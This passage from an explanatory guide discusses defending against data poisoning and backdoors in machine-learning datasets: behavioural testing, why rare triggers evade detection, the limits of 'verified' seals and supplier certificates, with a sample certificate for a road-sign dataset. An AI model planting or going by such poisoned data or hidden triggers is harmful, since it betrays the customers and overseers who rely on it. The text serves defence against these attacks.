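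Behavioural testing is done on the trained model, so it can find problems that nobody noticed in the data. Measuring accuracy by class would reveal Dahme's missing trucks, whoever relabelled them. Backdoors are harder to find because testers don't know the trigger. If it were any two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion possibilities. The NSA's rule of thumb is that sudden, dramatic changes in performance suggest an attack, while slow ones suggest natural drift. This doesn't help with a backdoor that causes neither.

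Results also depend on the test conditions. Someone who tested Nief and colleagues' wolf model without a system prompt would have seen a result of 12.9 per cent and might have dismissed it as noise. The company should therefore test the model with the same instructions and settings that its customers will use, and repeat the tests whenever these change.

For the road-sign company, the best use of limited time is probably to relabel a random sample of every safety-critical class, measure accuracy for each class, and look closely at new contributors. These steps would catch careless and moderately skilled attackers, but they offer little protection against someone who plants a few hundred well-chosen records with a rare trigger.

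### The word "verified"

A green "verified" mark next to a dataset can be worse than no mark if it leads people to skip these steps. The NSA's wording makes this mistake easy. The agency advises using only Wikipedia snapshots "verified by a trusted party", but a party that compared only digests would verify a vandalised snapshot.

A valid seal can even lead users to choose a poisoned copy over a clean one. Suppose release 3 contains 250 poisoned records, and a university finds and removes them from its mirror. The university's copy now fails the check against the lab's seal, while the poisoned original still passes. Users who follow the rules will reject the cleaned copy until the lab publishes a corrected release. The university should tell the lab at once and meanwhile sign its version under its own name, with a list of what it removed.

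Hubs could avoid much of the confusion with a more specific label, such as "Files match the release signed by the road-sign lab on 4 May 2026. Contents not reviewed." This label is longer and less reassuring, but people would know what had been checked.

### What a supplier's certificate is worth

NSA says customers who can't inspect a dataset themselves should strongly consider requiring a formal certification from the supplier that datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The certificate NSA wants from curators also covers inaccurate material and isn't limited to known problems.

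The word "known" makes the first certificate easy to give. A supplier who has never looked for poison can sign it truthfully. A certificate from May remains true even if the lab discovers a dishonest labeller in July, because nobody knew about him in May. The curators' version sounds stronger, but they certify only "to the best of their ability", which depends on what they tried. Nobody can honestly promise that a dataset of a billion records has no inaccuracies.

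Such a certificate still has some value. It discourages a supplier from knowingly selling bad data, and depending on the contract, it may give the customer a claim for damages if the supplier lied. It is worth much more if the supplier describes the work behind it. NSA says that curators should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that these work. For the road-sign dataset, a useful certificate might look like this:

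```
covers:       release 3, manifest <SHA-256 digest>
date:         4 May 2026
sources:      volunteers and websites; no generated images
checks:       two people relabelled 5,000 random photographs
              and 2,000 random stop signs without seeing
              the existing labels
result:       31 wrong labels, all corrected before sealing
not checked:  hidden triggers
notice:       customers hear within 3 days if the lab
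              finds poison in this release
```

The digest prevents the supplier from applying the certificate to a different version later. The company can use the line on what the lab didn't check to decide where to do its own tests. The promise of notice may be the most valuable part, since poison is often discovered only after the sale. If the data include text or labels from another model, the certificate should also list that model and the instructions it received.
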